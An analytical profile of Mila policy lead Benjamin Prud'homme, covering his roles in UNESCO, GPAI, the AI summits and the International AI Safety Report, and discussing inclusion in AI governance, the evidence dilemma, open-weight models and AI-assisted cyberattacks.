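# Benjamin Prud'homme on international coordination of AI governance

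## Who Prud'homme is and which international bodies he works with

Benjamin Prud'homme is a Quebec lawyer who leads policy work at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. He wants a global framework for equality in AI and a real role in governing AI for the communities it has left out. More recently, he has considered what multilateral bodies and middle powers (influential states, such as Canada, that are not superpowers) could do as the world order changes. His signed writing on these subjects is short and contains no design for a treaty or a new agency.

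In this report, a multilateral body is an organisation or process, such as the United Nations, in which many governments take part under agreed rules.

### Career and current post

The fullest account of his career is OECD.AI's *Benjamin Prud'Homme*, a profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies. He joined the Quebec Bar in 2013 and has advised Canada's Minister of Foreign Affairs on human rights and multilateral relations. The profile omits the minister's name and the years, so it isn't enough to connect him to any particular Canadian position of the time. It lists his interests in AI governance as multilateral forums, human rights, and the inclusion of marginalised communities throughout an AI system's life. The first two overlap with his work for the minister.

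Outside Mila, he sits on the boards of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Observatoire québécois des inégalités, which studies inequality in Quebec, and he is vice-president of Legal Aid Montreal. The oldest publication listed in Mila's *Benjamin Prud'homme* dates from the Covid-19 pandemic. It is a white paper he co-wrote on COVI, a Canadian contact-tracing app designed to warn people of infection risk without handing their data to a state authority or a company.

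Benjamin Prud'homme works at Mila, the AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. When the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) consulted outside experts on a framework for governing AI, it listed him as Mila's executive director of "AI for Humanity". Mila gives his title as Vice President, Policy, Safety and Global Affairs, though the wording varies from page to page, and he was still a vice-president there in 2026. Mila's *Leadership Team* lists him on the institute's executive committee. He leads its work on AI governance and public policy, AI literacy and responsible AI, along with a portfolio of applied "AI for Good" projects.

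Prud'homme's job includes public appearances. The programme of Mila's first AI policy conference, in January 2026, lists him as opening and closing the day and moderating a panel that included Karim Bardeesy, parliamentary secretary to Canada's industry minister. Later that year, CORIM, Montreal's council on international relations, interviewed him about the place Quebec should seek in the global AI race.

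### What his appointments show

Mila lists three expert appointments for Prud'homme: UNESCO's AI Ethics Experts Without Borders (a pool of specialists who help governments apply UNESCO's AI standards), the OECD.AI network of experts, and the UN's Consultative Network of AI Experts. IVADO's *Shaping the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Regulation* (2025), the report of a Montreal workshop where he spoke, gives a slightly different name for the UN network in his biography. He was also an expert for a working group on AI capacity building under the UN's Broadband Commission, which promotes internet access.

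An appointment like this is evidence that someone thought his advice worth having and that he agreed to give it. It is not evidence that he shares the organisation's policies (experts sometimes join such networks to argue with the people who run them), still less that the organisation acted on his advice. The OECD itself states, below the list of his publications on OECD.AI, that the opinions are the authors' own and need not reflect the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

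SCAI's *Benjamin Prud'homme* (2025), a biography from the Singapore government's conference on AI safety that April, repeats the OECD.AI biography almost word for word, so the two count as one source.

### The international bodies

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has nearly every state as a member. Canada belongs, and the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of December 2026. In November 2021 the member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which covers values such as human dignity and policy areas including gender, data and health. In it, the states agreed that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO recommendations aren't binding. Governments have to submit them to their competent authorities and report on what they have done, but a government that does nothing faces no penalty beyond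 some embarrassment. Besides the expert pool, Prud'homme's link to UNESCO is a book on gaps in AI governance that he co-edited for Mila and UNESCO in 2023.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is smaller and has strong roots in Montreal. Canada and France launched it in June 2020 with thirteen other founding members, including the United States, India, Japan and the European Union. China has never belonged. Governments would pick priorities, and working groups of outside experts would run projects on them, with support from centres in Montreal and Paris. In July 2024 the members merged GPAI with the OECD's work on AI, under the GPAI name, which brought the partnership to 44 countries. Its reports are advisory, and the OECD's AI principles, to which members subscribe, are also voluntary. Prud'homme co-led a GPAI project on equality and diversity within the working group on responsible AI.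 Catherine Régis, a law professor affiliated with Mila, co-chaired that group from 2021 to 2023, according to her biography in the IVADO report. Montreal's AI policy world is small, so it was easier to get a seat at GPAI from Mila than from most places.

The AI summit series has no charter, permanent membership or standing secretariat. Each host government chooses whom to invite and sets the theme, which has changed considerably.

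| Summit | Date | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | A shared understanding of the risks of the most capable AI systems, and joint work on them |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance |
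| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | Measurable benefits for people, planet and progress, with more weight on the Global South |

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. The governments there also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs and Prud'homme has contributed to. Summit declarations are political statements, and a government can decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris.

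The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) is a 40-member expert body that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 to summarise existing research on AI for governments.

The international bodies through which Prud'homme has worked all rely on persuasion. By contrast, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. None of his published biographies mentions a role in that treaty, which is a little surprising for a human rights lawyer with a diplomatic past, though he may simply not have been asked to take part.

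### Middle powers, and two meanings of inclusion

In diplomacy, a middle power is a state with considerable diplomatic and economic weight that is not a superpower. Writers on AI have shifted the term's meaning towards technical capacity. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a think-tank comment, sorts countries into AI superpowers, middle powers and developing countries, with advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities mostly in the United States and China. Bengio and his co-authors prefer "mid-sized economies" in a note co-signed by Paris Peace Forum staff. They warn that countries that can neither build leading models nor get the hardware to train them will have to choose "between dependence and weakness", as reported in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

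"Middle powers" is also used in a looser, more political way, to suggest that these countries should act together. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good?* presents them as the makings of an alternative to the race between Washington and Beijing, with Canada as a possible anchor. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, people at a closed meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 similarly hoped for a new authority over AI companies, separate from both superpowers. Prud'homme used "middle-powers" in the abstract of his 2025 workshop talk without defining it, so the word alone doesn't show that he was calling for a coalition.

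"Inclusion" needs the same care, because people in this field use it to mean two things. One is that more people benefit from AI because they have the internet access, computing power, skills and tools in their own language. The other is that more people have a seat where governments and companies set the rules. A country could have cheap access to excellent foreign models but no influence over how they work, or have scientists on a UN panel while most of its schools have no internet.

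The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, has drawn both kinds of demand. Chatham House framed the meeting around the technological gap between countries, which mainly concerns who has AI and who gains from it. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) focused on who takes part. It recommended regional consultations, written submissions and explicit targets for balance, so that the dialogue would reflect "not only those who build AI, but also those it governs".

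In *AI for everyone?* (2024), a post for OECD.AI, Prud'homme and Paola Ricaurte Quijano, a scholar at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, write that access to AI doesn't necessarily give women and other marginalised groups a part in shaping it. They also claim that AI can benefit everyone only if marginalised communities take an active part in every phase of its development, use and governance. This claim is the part of their argument most open to doubt. A government might spread the gains of AI widely even if very few people made the decisions, and a forum that included every community might fail to agree on anything. The post gives examples of programmes that widen participation, but no comparison showing that wider participation produced wider benefits.

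### Four kinds of evidence about his views

The few texts Prud'homme signed are the best evidence of his views, but even *AI for everyone?* needs some caution. OECD.AI's page *Paola Ricaurte Quijano* lists it among her publications too, whereas Mila's *Insights* carries a December 2024 version under his name alone. He plainly stands behind it, but outsiders can't tell which of the two wrote a given sentence. Much of it also summarises the GPAI project's recommendations, so it shows what he was willing to recommend to policymakers more than how he would rank those recommendations against other goals. His name in a long list of contributors is much weaker evidence. About 100 experts contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, so it would be a mistake to read any one sentence of it as his opinion.

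Prud'homme also edited or co-led other works. *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, from IT for Change, which served as a consultant to the GPAI project, confirms that he and Ricaurte Quijano led the project. Leading a project or editing a book shows what someone considers worth years of effort, but not every recommendation or chapter reflects their own views, since an editor may well include a good essay they disagree with.

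Reports of talks are harder to use. The IVADO volume shows why, because it contains both Prud'homme's own words and the organisers' version. In the programme, he wrote that he would discuss "the role middle-powers and multilateral organizations could play". In the summary they published afterwards, the organisers wrote that he "highlighted the need to involve" them, which turns a question about what these actors could do into a claim that they are needed. He may well have said that, but the stronger wording is the editorial team's. The summary also mixes his account of the International AI Safety Report with his own reflections, and in places the two can't be separated. A report like this is good evidence of the subjects he raised but only fair evidence of the positions he took. The BetaKit article about the Ottawa meeting can't be used as evidence of either, because the reporter agreed not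 to attribute any remarks except Bengio's opening address, which was on the record.

Mila's institutional papers are the weakest evidence of Prud'homme's own views. In March 2025 the institute published a policy paper on the UN Scientific Panel, but his position as vice-president in charge of policy is not enough reason to treat it as his. The Centre on Media, Technology and Democracy's *Toute l'équipe* credits Anna Jahn, formerly Mila's senior director of public policy and inclusion, with contributing to recommendations for the panel during her time there. Mila's *Canadian AI Going Global*, a review of the institute's diplomacy in 2025, describes its president, Valérie Pisano, as leading that effort. It is reasonable to infer that Prud'homme found what his institute published in his own field acceptable, but attributing more specific views to him requires a text published under his name.

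## Inclusion and human rights: the UNESCO book and the GPAI equality project

Prud'homme's main work on inclusion consists of the 2023 UNESCO book and the GPAI equality project, which published its results in 2024. Both start from the complaint that a few countries, companies and professions decide how AI develops, while many of the people affected have no part in those decisions. Their remedies differ. In the book, he and four co-authors wanted governments and independent experts to steer research, but by late 2024 he was writing that the people affected should help govern AI at every stage.

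### A book about what AI governance lacked

In 2021 Mila and UNESCO put out a worldwide call for essays on the "missing links" in AI governance, or topics the debate had neglected. Prud'homme, Régis and Golnoosh Farnadi, a computer scientist who studies fairness in algorithms, published 18 of the submissions in *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023). The subjects include independent audits of AI systems, Indigenous rights, the British Parliament, deepfakes and autonomous weapons.

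In their introduction, the editors wrote that "global and inclusive conversations are essential" for understanding the challenges of AI and finding new ways to meet them. They wanted room for opposing views, because the people who build, use and study AI each see something different. Their argument is that a wider group will notice more problems. It doesn't follow that everyone in the group should share in the decisions, and the editors didn't claim that it did.

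In the press release for the March 2023 launch, Mila (2023) quoted Prud'homme describing the book's voices as "sometimes optimistic, sometimes discordant, but always relevant". He added that the book highlighted the need for regulatory frameworks, both to gain from AI and to reduce its risks. He didn't say whether he meant national or international frameworks.

The call was open to anyone, but each of the three lead editors co-wrote a chapter, and Kate Crawford's contribution is an extract from her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. The introduction has no figures on how many people answered the call or where they lived, so readers can't judge how far it reached.

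### Why companies neglect useful AI

Prud'homme wrote the chapter "Innovation Ecosystems for Socially Beneficial AI" with Bengio, Allison Cohen, Amanda Leal de Lima Alves and Noah Oder. They argue that governments have concentrated on funding the AI industry broadly or on cracking down on harmful uses, and that neither does much for applications that would help people but earn little money. They support regulation but leave its details to others and focus on these applications, which companies have no commercial reason to develop.

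They borrow a list of three ways in which AI developed for profit goes wrong. Some products fail in ways that their makers didn't foresee, like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it was posting racist and misogynistic messages. Others miss an opportunity, like a tool for detecting skin cancer that worked well on light skin but poorly on dark skin. Products in the last group, such as a system for guessing whether someone is gay, have no clear benefit to society. They don't discuss the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI, which has since become Bengio's main concern.

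The chapter's longest example is antibiotics. Bacteria evolve resistance to existing drugs, and in 2019 resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths and were associated with 4.95 million. A new antibiotic could save many lives, but it is a bad investment for its developer. Few people carry a newly resistant strain at first, so the market is small. If the drug works, it stops the strain from spreading, which keeps the market small. Doctors also hold the drug in reserve to delay further resistance, and antibiotics sell cheaply. Development takes about ten years, so if a company waits until enough people are ill to make the drug profitable, it starts too late.

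AI could speed up the search by exploring many more candidate molecules. The authors see three obstacles: companies keep their data private, start-ups and poorer countries lack AI expertise, and most university labs are too small and too loosely organised to pursue a single practical goal.

The authors compare this situation to the tragedy of the commons, which the economist William Forster Lloyd described in 1833. Farmers who share a pasture each gain by grazing more cattle, until there is no grass left for anyone. The comparison is loose, because Lloyd's farmers overuse something that already exists, whereas nobody is making the new antibiotic. Economists would call this the undersupply of a public good. Either way, if something benefits everyone and profits no one, somebody has to pay for it on everyone's behalf. The authors believe only the state has enough influence over industry to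 arrange this.

They make seven recommendations to governments:

1. Train people at every level, from basic digital literacy to advanced research.
2. Support socially useful research from the first experiments to its adoption by industry.
3. Build strong centres for AI research and training.
4. Fund every stage of development, so that good ideas don't die halfway.
5. Help start-ups that work on social problems, and connect them to larger companies.
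6. Pay for research that has great social value but little commercial value.
7. Set up a framework for sharing data while protecting privacy.

A government could do most of this alone, but the third and sixth recommendations involve cooperation between countries. For the third, the authors cite the European Commission's 2020 plan to overcome the fragmentation of Europe's research centres, and suggest that other regions with scarce resources could also combine their efforts. In the sixth, they recommend government-funded international organisations for the most expensive fields, which would choose the direction of research, draft contracts for the work and define what counts as success. Their independence would let them plan over a longer period "with fewer political demands", though they would have to report openly on their activities. The authors don't say which countries would join, how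 members would split the cost or who would settle disagreements.

The antibiotics example supports these organisations more strongly than the authors' own argument does. A government deciding whether to pay for a new antibiotic is in much the same position as the company. It would bear the cost while every other country shared the benefit, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay. Some governments pay anyway (the authors mention pilot schemes in Sweden, Germany and the United States), but national funding is likely to fall short for the same reason as private funding.

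The proposals also depend heavily on experts. Governments would turn to centres of excellence to find neglected research and judge grant applications, and Mila, which the authors cite as a successful research hub, could expect to be one. Patients, teachers and other people with a stake in the research have no defined role in choosing it. This differs from the essay Prud'homme signed in 2024, but it doesn't prove that he changed his mind, because he had different co-authors and the chapter is about funding research, while the essay covers AI governance as a whole.

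### The 2022 Internet Governance Forum

Prud'homme and colleagues from Mila and UNESCO proposed a workshop devoted to inclusion for the 2022 Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting with no power to make rules. In the proposal, IGF's *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2022), he is the first organiser but not a speaker. The organisers asked what opportunities and limits minorities face in AI governance, and how technical and social researchers could work together on the rights of women and minorities.

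They also wrote that AI governance needed more people from the Global South (the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) before the world could adopt common standards for responsible AI. Presumably they meant that countries are more willing to adopt rules they helped write. That would be a useful argument for inclusion because it appeals to governments that care more about getting standards adopted than about fairness.

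The list of speakers fitted the argument badly because the proposal had no speaker from a Global South government or organisation. Two of the three, Régis and Farnadi, came under the UN's Western European and Others Group, and the third, Prateek Sibal, worked for UNESCO. These labels may reflect where someone works more than where they are from, and other people could join the round table.

### The GPAI equality project

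The GPAI project that Prud'homme led with Ricaurte Quijano involved far more people from outside Montreal. It produced a main report, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, and a shorter guide for policymakers. Mila hosted the launch on 26 November 2024, according to Research ICT Africa's *Mila, CEIMIA and GPAI launch report and policy guide on gender equality* (2024). (CEIMIA is GPAI's Montreal centre.)

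Substantive equality means equality in actual outcomes and opportunities, rather than identical treatment under the rules. A law that lets anyone appeal an automated decision treats everyone alike, but is of little use to someone who can't afford a lawyer or doesn't know a computer made the decision.

Prud'homme and Ricaurte Quijano write in *AI for everyone?* that more than 200 people from over 50 countries took part in the consultations. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, ran the regional and group-specific consultations with Research ICT Africa and Data-Pop Alliance. IT for Change helped build the framework for analysing the regional findings. Organisations including an association of blind people in Guatemala and a First Nations health commission in Quebec helped the project reach marginalised communities.

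Two hundred people from fifty countries is about four per country. Consultation on this scale can turn up problems that a committee in Montreal or Paris would not have thought of, but it can't show how common those problems are or what most women or disabled people in any one country want.

Isadora Hellegren Létourneau of Mila wrote the *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, with contributions from the two project leads. The guide sorts the project's 14 main recommendations into four groups.

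| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Inclusive design | Bring marginalised groups into technical and other roles; train institutions to include them; permit the processing of special categories of data, such as ethnicity; fund new approaches to research and design |
| Participation in governance | Consult the public effectively; build marginalised groups' skills; give people a legal right to take part before decisions; protect collective rights over data and AI |
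| Transparency and accountability | Give people a right to information about AI systems; require human rights impact assessments; hold public bodies accountable for their algorithms |
| Access to justice | Strengthen liability for discrimination; let equality bodies start cases themselves; ease the burden of proof on claimants |

The legal right to take part before decisions are made matters most for influence. Suppose a welfare agency plans to buy software that flags possible fraud. The people it will screen may not hear of the software until it has wrongly stopped someone's payments. By then the agency has signed a contract and has strong reason to defend its choice.

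The proposed remedy is a law modelled on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions from the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Under the convention, the public can take part while all options are still open, and authorities must take due account of the outcome of that participation. People can go to court if authorities ignore these rights.

In rough outline, a welfare agency following the guide would first identify the groups most at risk from the software and invite their representatives to help plan the process. It would pay them for their time, supply interpreters and explain the system without jargon. It would hear them before buying anything, and afterwards tell them how it had used what they said. The agency would have to take due account of their objections but wouldn't have to accept them. It could still buy the software against their advice, but it couldn't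 lawfully skip hearing them.

Most of the 14 recommendations are for national governments, and Hellegren Létourneau addresses the guide to national policymakers. The guide discusses other countries mainly in two places. It says governments should check whether existing treaties protect the rights at stake, and that their laws should hold foreign as well as domestic AI providers accountable for discrimination. Holding foreign providers accountable would be hard for a small country whose public services depend on a foreign company's model, and the guide gives no method for doing it. The Aarhus model is also limited because a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and Canada, where Mila ran the project, has never joined the Aarhus Convention.

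### The argument of "AI for everyone?"

*AI for everyone?*, the essay that accompanied the report, begins with the data AI systems learn from. This data records a society in which some groups have long had less money, schooling and power, so the systems tend to reproduce those differences and can make them worse. Prud'homme and Ricaurte Quijano find similar gaps in the design, development and governance of AI, so better data alone wouldn't be enough. They add that equality is among the areas of AI governance with the least investment, though they give no figures.

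They conclude that policy has to address the exclusion itself. They think inviting a few more people to discussions about AI is not enough, because those discussions still start from the technology. They want to start from communities and involve them in developing the technology they need. Their examples include a network of nearly 100 feminist AI researchers and activists, and a Mila programme that prepares Indigenous people for careers in AI.

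Because AI can deeply affect people's lives, they should have a legally protected right to a real say in how others develop and use it. This is a stronger argument than the essay's claim that AI will benefit everyone only if marginalised communities take part, because it holds even if their participation doesn't improve the results. Similarly, a defendant has a right to a hearing even if the verdict would have been the same without one.

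Because safeguards will sometimes fail, the two authors argue that people need to be able to find out how a system works, show that it harmed them and get a remedy. They also recommend the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries' policies and commitments. This recommendation is the nearest they come to explaining how pressure from abroad might change a government's behaviour, since a minister may dislike seeing their country score worse than a neighbour.

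Their demands for international collaboration are broad. They call near the start for "a strong global framework" to help policymakers achieve gender equality and diversity in AI, and write near the end that putting the project's ideas into "global regulations and legislation" will take a lot of coordination. They also say that institutions should invest in their own capacity and that of others, and that international actors should make the global majority (roughly, the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America) an integral part of AI governance.

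In the same passage, Prud'homme and Ricaurte Quijano say that no single solution fits every country. A global framework can still leave room for local freedom, as human rights treaties do when they set a common minimum and let each state decide how to meet it. They may have had something like this in mind, but they don't say so. They also don't say which body would run the framework, whether it would bind anyone or who would pay for it. The 2023 chapter is more specific about what its proposed organisations would do.

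### Does participation bring influence?

The best objection to all this is in a chapter of *Missing Links in AI Governance*, the book Prud'homme edited. Marie-Therese Png, then a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute and previously an adviser to a UN panel on digital cooperation, wrote the chapter about what development scholars call the paradox of participation. An institution can include more people while the harm to them continues. Including them may even strengthen those already in charge, who can then say they consulted everyone. Png argues that inclusion has a purpose only if it redistributes resources, control of the agenda and power over decisions.

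She describes several ways in which people can take part in AI governance discussions without having any influence. Many forums are invitation-only, work in English, and follow agendas set by powerful states and companies. Diplomatic manners favour whoever is already in charge, so a delegate who objects too strongly seems rude. Vague phrases such as "AI for good" let rich governments and companies choose the meaning that suits them. Civil society groups often do consultation work unpaid, while the companies taking part have far larger budgets.

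Png also warns against treating a government as the voice of its people. In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged the government's national digital identity system in court, and Png counts the case as a success. A Kenyan official at a UN meeting might well have defended the system. The case also supports the GPAI project's emphasis on access to justice, because the two groups got their result by enforcing legal rights.

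Png shows that participation can fail to bring influence, but not that it usually fails. She also addresses her recommendations to existing institutions, which she writes have no incentive to redistribute power, so somebody would have to force or persuade them to do it. She sees some hope in forums led by countries of the Global South, such as the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN.

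The GPAI project does fairly well against several of Png's complaints. One of its two leads worked in Mexico, and organisations from Latin America, Africa and India did much of the consulting and analysis. The guide provides for interpreters, pay for participants and a duty to report back. Png would probably still ask who made the final decisions. The people consulted could influence a set of recommendations, but those recommendations did not bind any government.

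According to a notice at the front of Hellegren Létourneau's guide, GPAI's experts had planned the work before the merger with the OECD, so it never went to the members of either body for approval and shouldn't be read as their position. The members didn't reject the recommendations, and the lack of approval doesn't reflect on their quality. Skipping approval may have kept the text sharper, since dozens of governments might have removed whatever any one of them disliked. But it also meant that no government had to commit to anything, which is a serious weakness in a project about bringing excluded people into governance.

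In May 2025, a training session on internet governance in Africa focused on the report. In the slides, Mpho Moyo asked participants to look for practical measures that would suit their own countries. The training could influence officials later, but that would be a much smaller effect than a government changing a law.

Prud'homme's essay and guide give no example of a government changing a decision about AI because of what marginalised groups said when consulted. In the essay, he and Ricaurte Quijano concede that taking action "may be the toughest part of all". The two texts set out conditions that might make consultation more effective: it should take place before the decision, include money for participants and be backed by legal rights. The guide's last step, in which officials report how they used each group's contributions, would also provide evidence of whether consultation changes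 decisions, since outsiders could compare what people asked for with what the government did.

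## Frontier safety: the International AI Safety Report and the AI summits

While co-leading the GPAI equality project, Prud'homme also helped run the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio chairs. The review is part of frontier safety, the work on severe risks from the most capable AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. His role in it is the main reason to think his emphasis has moved away from inclusion.

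### How the report works

The governments at Bletchley Park wanted a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models. Bengio (2024) published an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in time for the Seoul summit. Bengio (2025) published the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, just before the Paris summit, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) finished the second before the New Delhi summit.

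Each participating government or organisation nominates one person to an advisory panel. For the 2025 edition, Kenya chose someone from its technology ministry and Chile chose a university researcher. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel then comments on a combined draft, as do companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior researchers. The writers, under Bengio, have full discretion over the text and use whichever comments they think appropriate. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition, which covers their products.

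Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, as the inspiration for the AI report. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, whereas no government can veto a sentence of the AI report. This lets the writers work faster and more bluntly, but it also means no government has agreed to what they wrote.

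The writers don't recommend specific policies. They can say that a safeguard often fails, but not that a government should ban models that rely on it. This rule probably makes it easier for China, the European Union and the United Kingdom to nominate people to the same panel, since none of them has to accept another's approach to regulation.

| Edition | Experts | Who nominated the panel | Mila staff in the secretariat |
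|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Prud'homme |
| First, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Prud'homme and one colleague |
| Second, February 2026 | Over 100 | "Over 30 countries and international organisations" | Prud'homme and four colleagues |

Other accounts give different numbers, partly because they mix up the groups. In 2025, governments and international organisations nominated only the 33 panel members, but Mila said in its launch notice that they nominated all 96 experts. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries and three organisations, though its figure is easy to misread as more than 30 countries. The United States is not on that list, although it had nominated a Commerce Department official for both earlier editions.

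### What Prud'homme did for it

All three editions list Prud'homme in the secretariat, which Mila shares with a British government institute. The interim report names no one else in the secretariat and lists the British staff only as the "UK Government Secretariat". By autumn 2025 Mila had five people in the secretariat. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) both list the same five. The team published these two short supplements because the field was changing too fast for one report a year.

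Prud'homme's place in the secretariat does not make him an author of the report. The January 2025 edition directs questions about the publication to the secretariat and questions about its content to the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, who also worked at Mila. No edition explains what each member of the secretariat did. Prud'homme clearly helped to organise the work, and he may have done much more.

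His list of publications on Mila's site includes the 2025 report, but the entry also credits the government nominees and the British officials, so being credited there doesn't necessarily mean he helped write it. The list also includes the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of the conference he attended in Singapore in April 2025. The *Consensus*, which had more than 80 contributors, divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them after release. It is an agenda for scientists, so it is little evidence of what Prud'homme would want governments to do.

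### The Montreal talk of September 2025

Prud'homme presented the report at the Montreal workshop on 19 September 2025. According to the organisers' summary, published by IVADO, he stressed that the report is a scientific assessment to inform policymakers, not a strategy. He said it assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques can reduce them.

He then went through the findings. Some harms are well established, such as scams, biased outputs and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Others, including biological misuse and the loss of human control, are still emerging, and experts disagree about whether they are a few years or decades away. He said that AI agents, which can browse the web and write code with little supervision, still struggled with complex reasoning over many steps. That account is now out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step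 Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built.

The summary gives the number of experts as "over 70", which fits the interim report, but it covers developments that Bengio highlighted only in the 2025 edition. The summary also says the report calls for stronger international collaboration, which seems to conflict with the rule against recommending policy. British and French ministers made a similar appeal in their foreword to the 2025 edition, so Prud'homme may have been passing on their view or giving his own.

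The part of the talk most directly relevant to policy was about what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. According to the report, governments that act early on limited evidence may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be unprepared when AI changes quickly and leave people exposed to serious risks.

### The dilemma in practice: cyberattacks

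A minister who read the 2026 edition when it came out that February would have had a reasonable case for restricting access to AI models that are good at hacking. Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI system in one competition found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. An AI developer had also disclosed that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a break-in.

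There was also a reasonable case for waiting. One AI system had placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students, but solved nothing in a professional one. Nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. Several kinds of attack were increasing, but perhaps only because security teams had become better at detecting them. The tests were unreliable, since a model can score too high if it saw the answers in training and too low if the testers don't bring out its full ability. Restrictions could also weaken security, because defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

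The evidence came that autumn. On 3 November, British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements may not describe quite the same thing, but together they suggest that attacks had been increasing for weeks before officials could say so. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review from the same month, rates the evidence on AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud as strong. A minister who had waited for strong evidence would therefore have received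 it only after the attacks had begun.

However, the agency found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A government that spent the spring of 2026 pressing hospitals and companies to update their software would have been right to do so even if the attacks had never come. The dilemma is hard only when acting early would be expensive or harmful if the threat never appeared, which is true of restricting access to models but not of fixing known flaws. In the organisers' summary, Prud'homme presents a choice between acting and waiting, without distinguishing between these two kinds of precaution.

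### Open-weight models

Prud'homme illustrated the dilemma with the debate over open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of these models, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. According to the organisers' summary, he said that these models help transparency and research but also make malicious use easier. The summary doesn't record which consideration he thought mattered more, or whether he favoured any restrictions.

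Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models are especially useful to people and organisations with few resources. But they add that a developer can't recall a model after release, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody can monitor what they do with it on their own computers.

Acting early makes more sense because a government can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, but it can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have already copied. However, a strict rule would most hurt countries that can't build leading models themselves, many of them in the Global South. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, made "responsible openness" of models one of his priorities in a foreword to the 2026 edition, alongside fair access to computing power and data. The question of open weights therefore brings Prud'homme's two subjects, safety and inclusion, into conflict,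 and it would be useful to know his answer.

The British evidence gives some support to worries about open models. The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the falling cost of attacks partly to cheap open models, but also to people illegally reselling access to other models. Restricting open models would make them harder for attackers to use but would not affect the illegal resale of access to other models.

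### "AI safety" as a political term

In the abstract of his talk, Prud'homme said he would reflect on the politicisation of the term "AI safety", and the organisers confirm that he did. Neither the abstract nor the organisers' account records what he concluded.

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, wrote in the safety report's foreword that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". At the Paris summit the next month, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. A few days later Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

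Some researchers and campaigners think the term "AI safety" leaves out harms that are already happening. During Mila's AI policy week in January 2026, a round table on "ecological AI safety" began with the complaint that safety debates emphasise catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, then turned to the energy and water that AI uses now. Some politicians, by contrast, treat AI safety as an obstacle to growth.

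### Did his emphasis shift?

His job titles are the most obvious evidence that Prud'homme moved from inclusion to safety.

| Date | Title | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Executive Director, AI for Humanity | Conseil de l'innovation du Québec |
| By April 2024 | Vice-President, Policy, Society and Global Affairs | Mila |
| By October 2024 | Vice-President, Policy, Safety and Global Affairs | Mila |
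| September 2025 | Vice President, Public Policy, Safety and Global Affairs | IVADO |
| January 2026 | Vice President, Public Policy and Global Affairs | Mila's conference programme |
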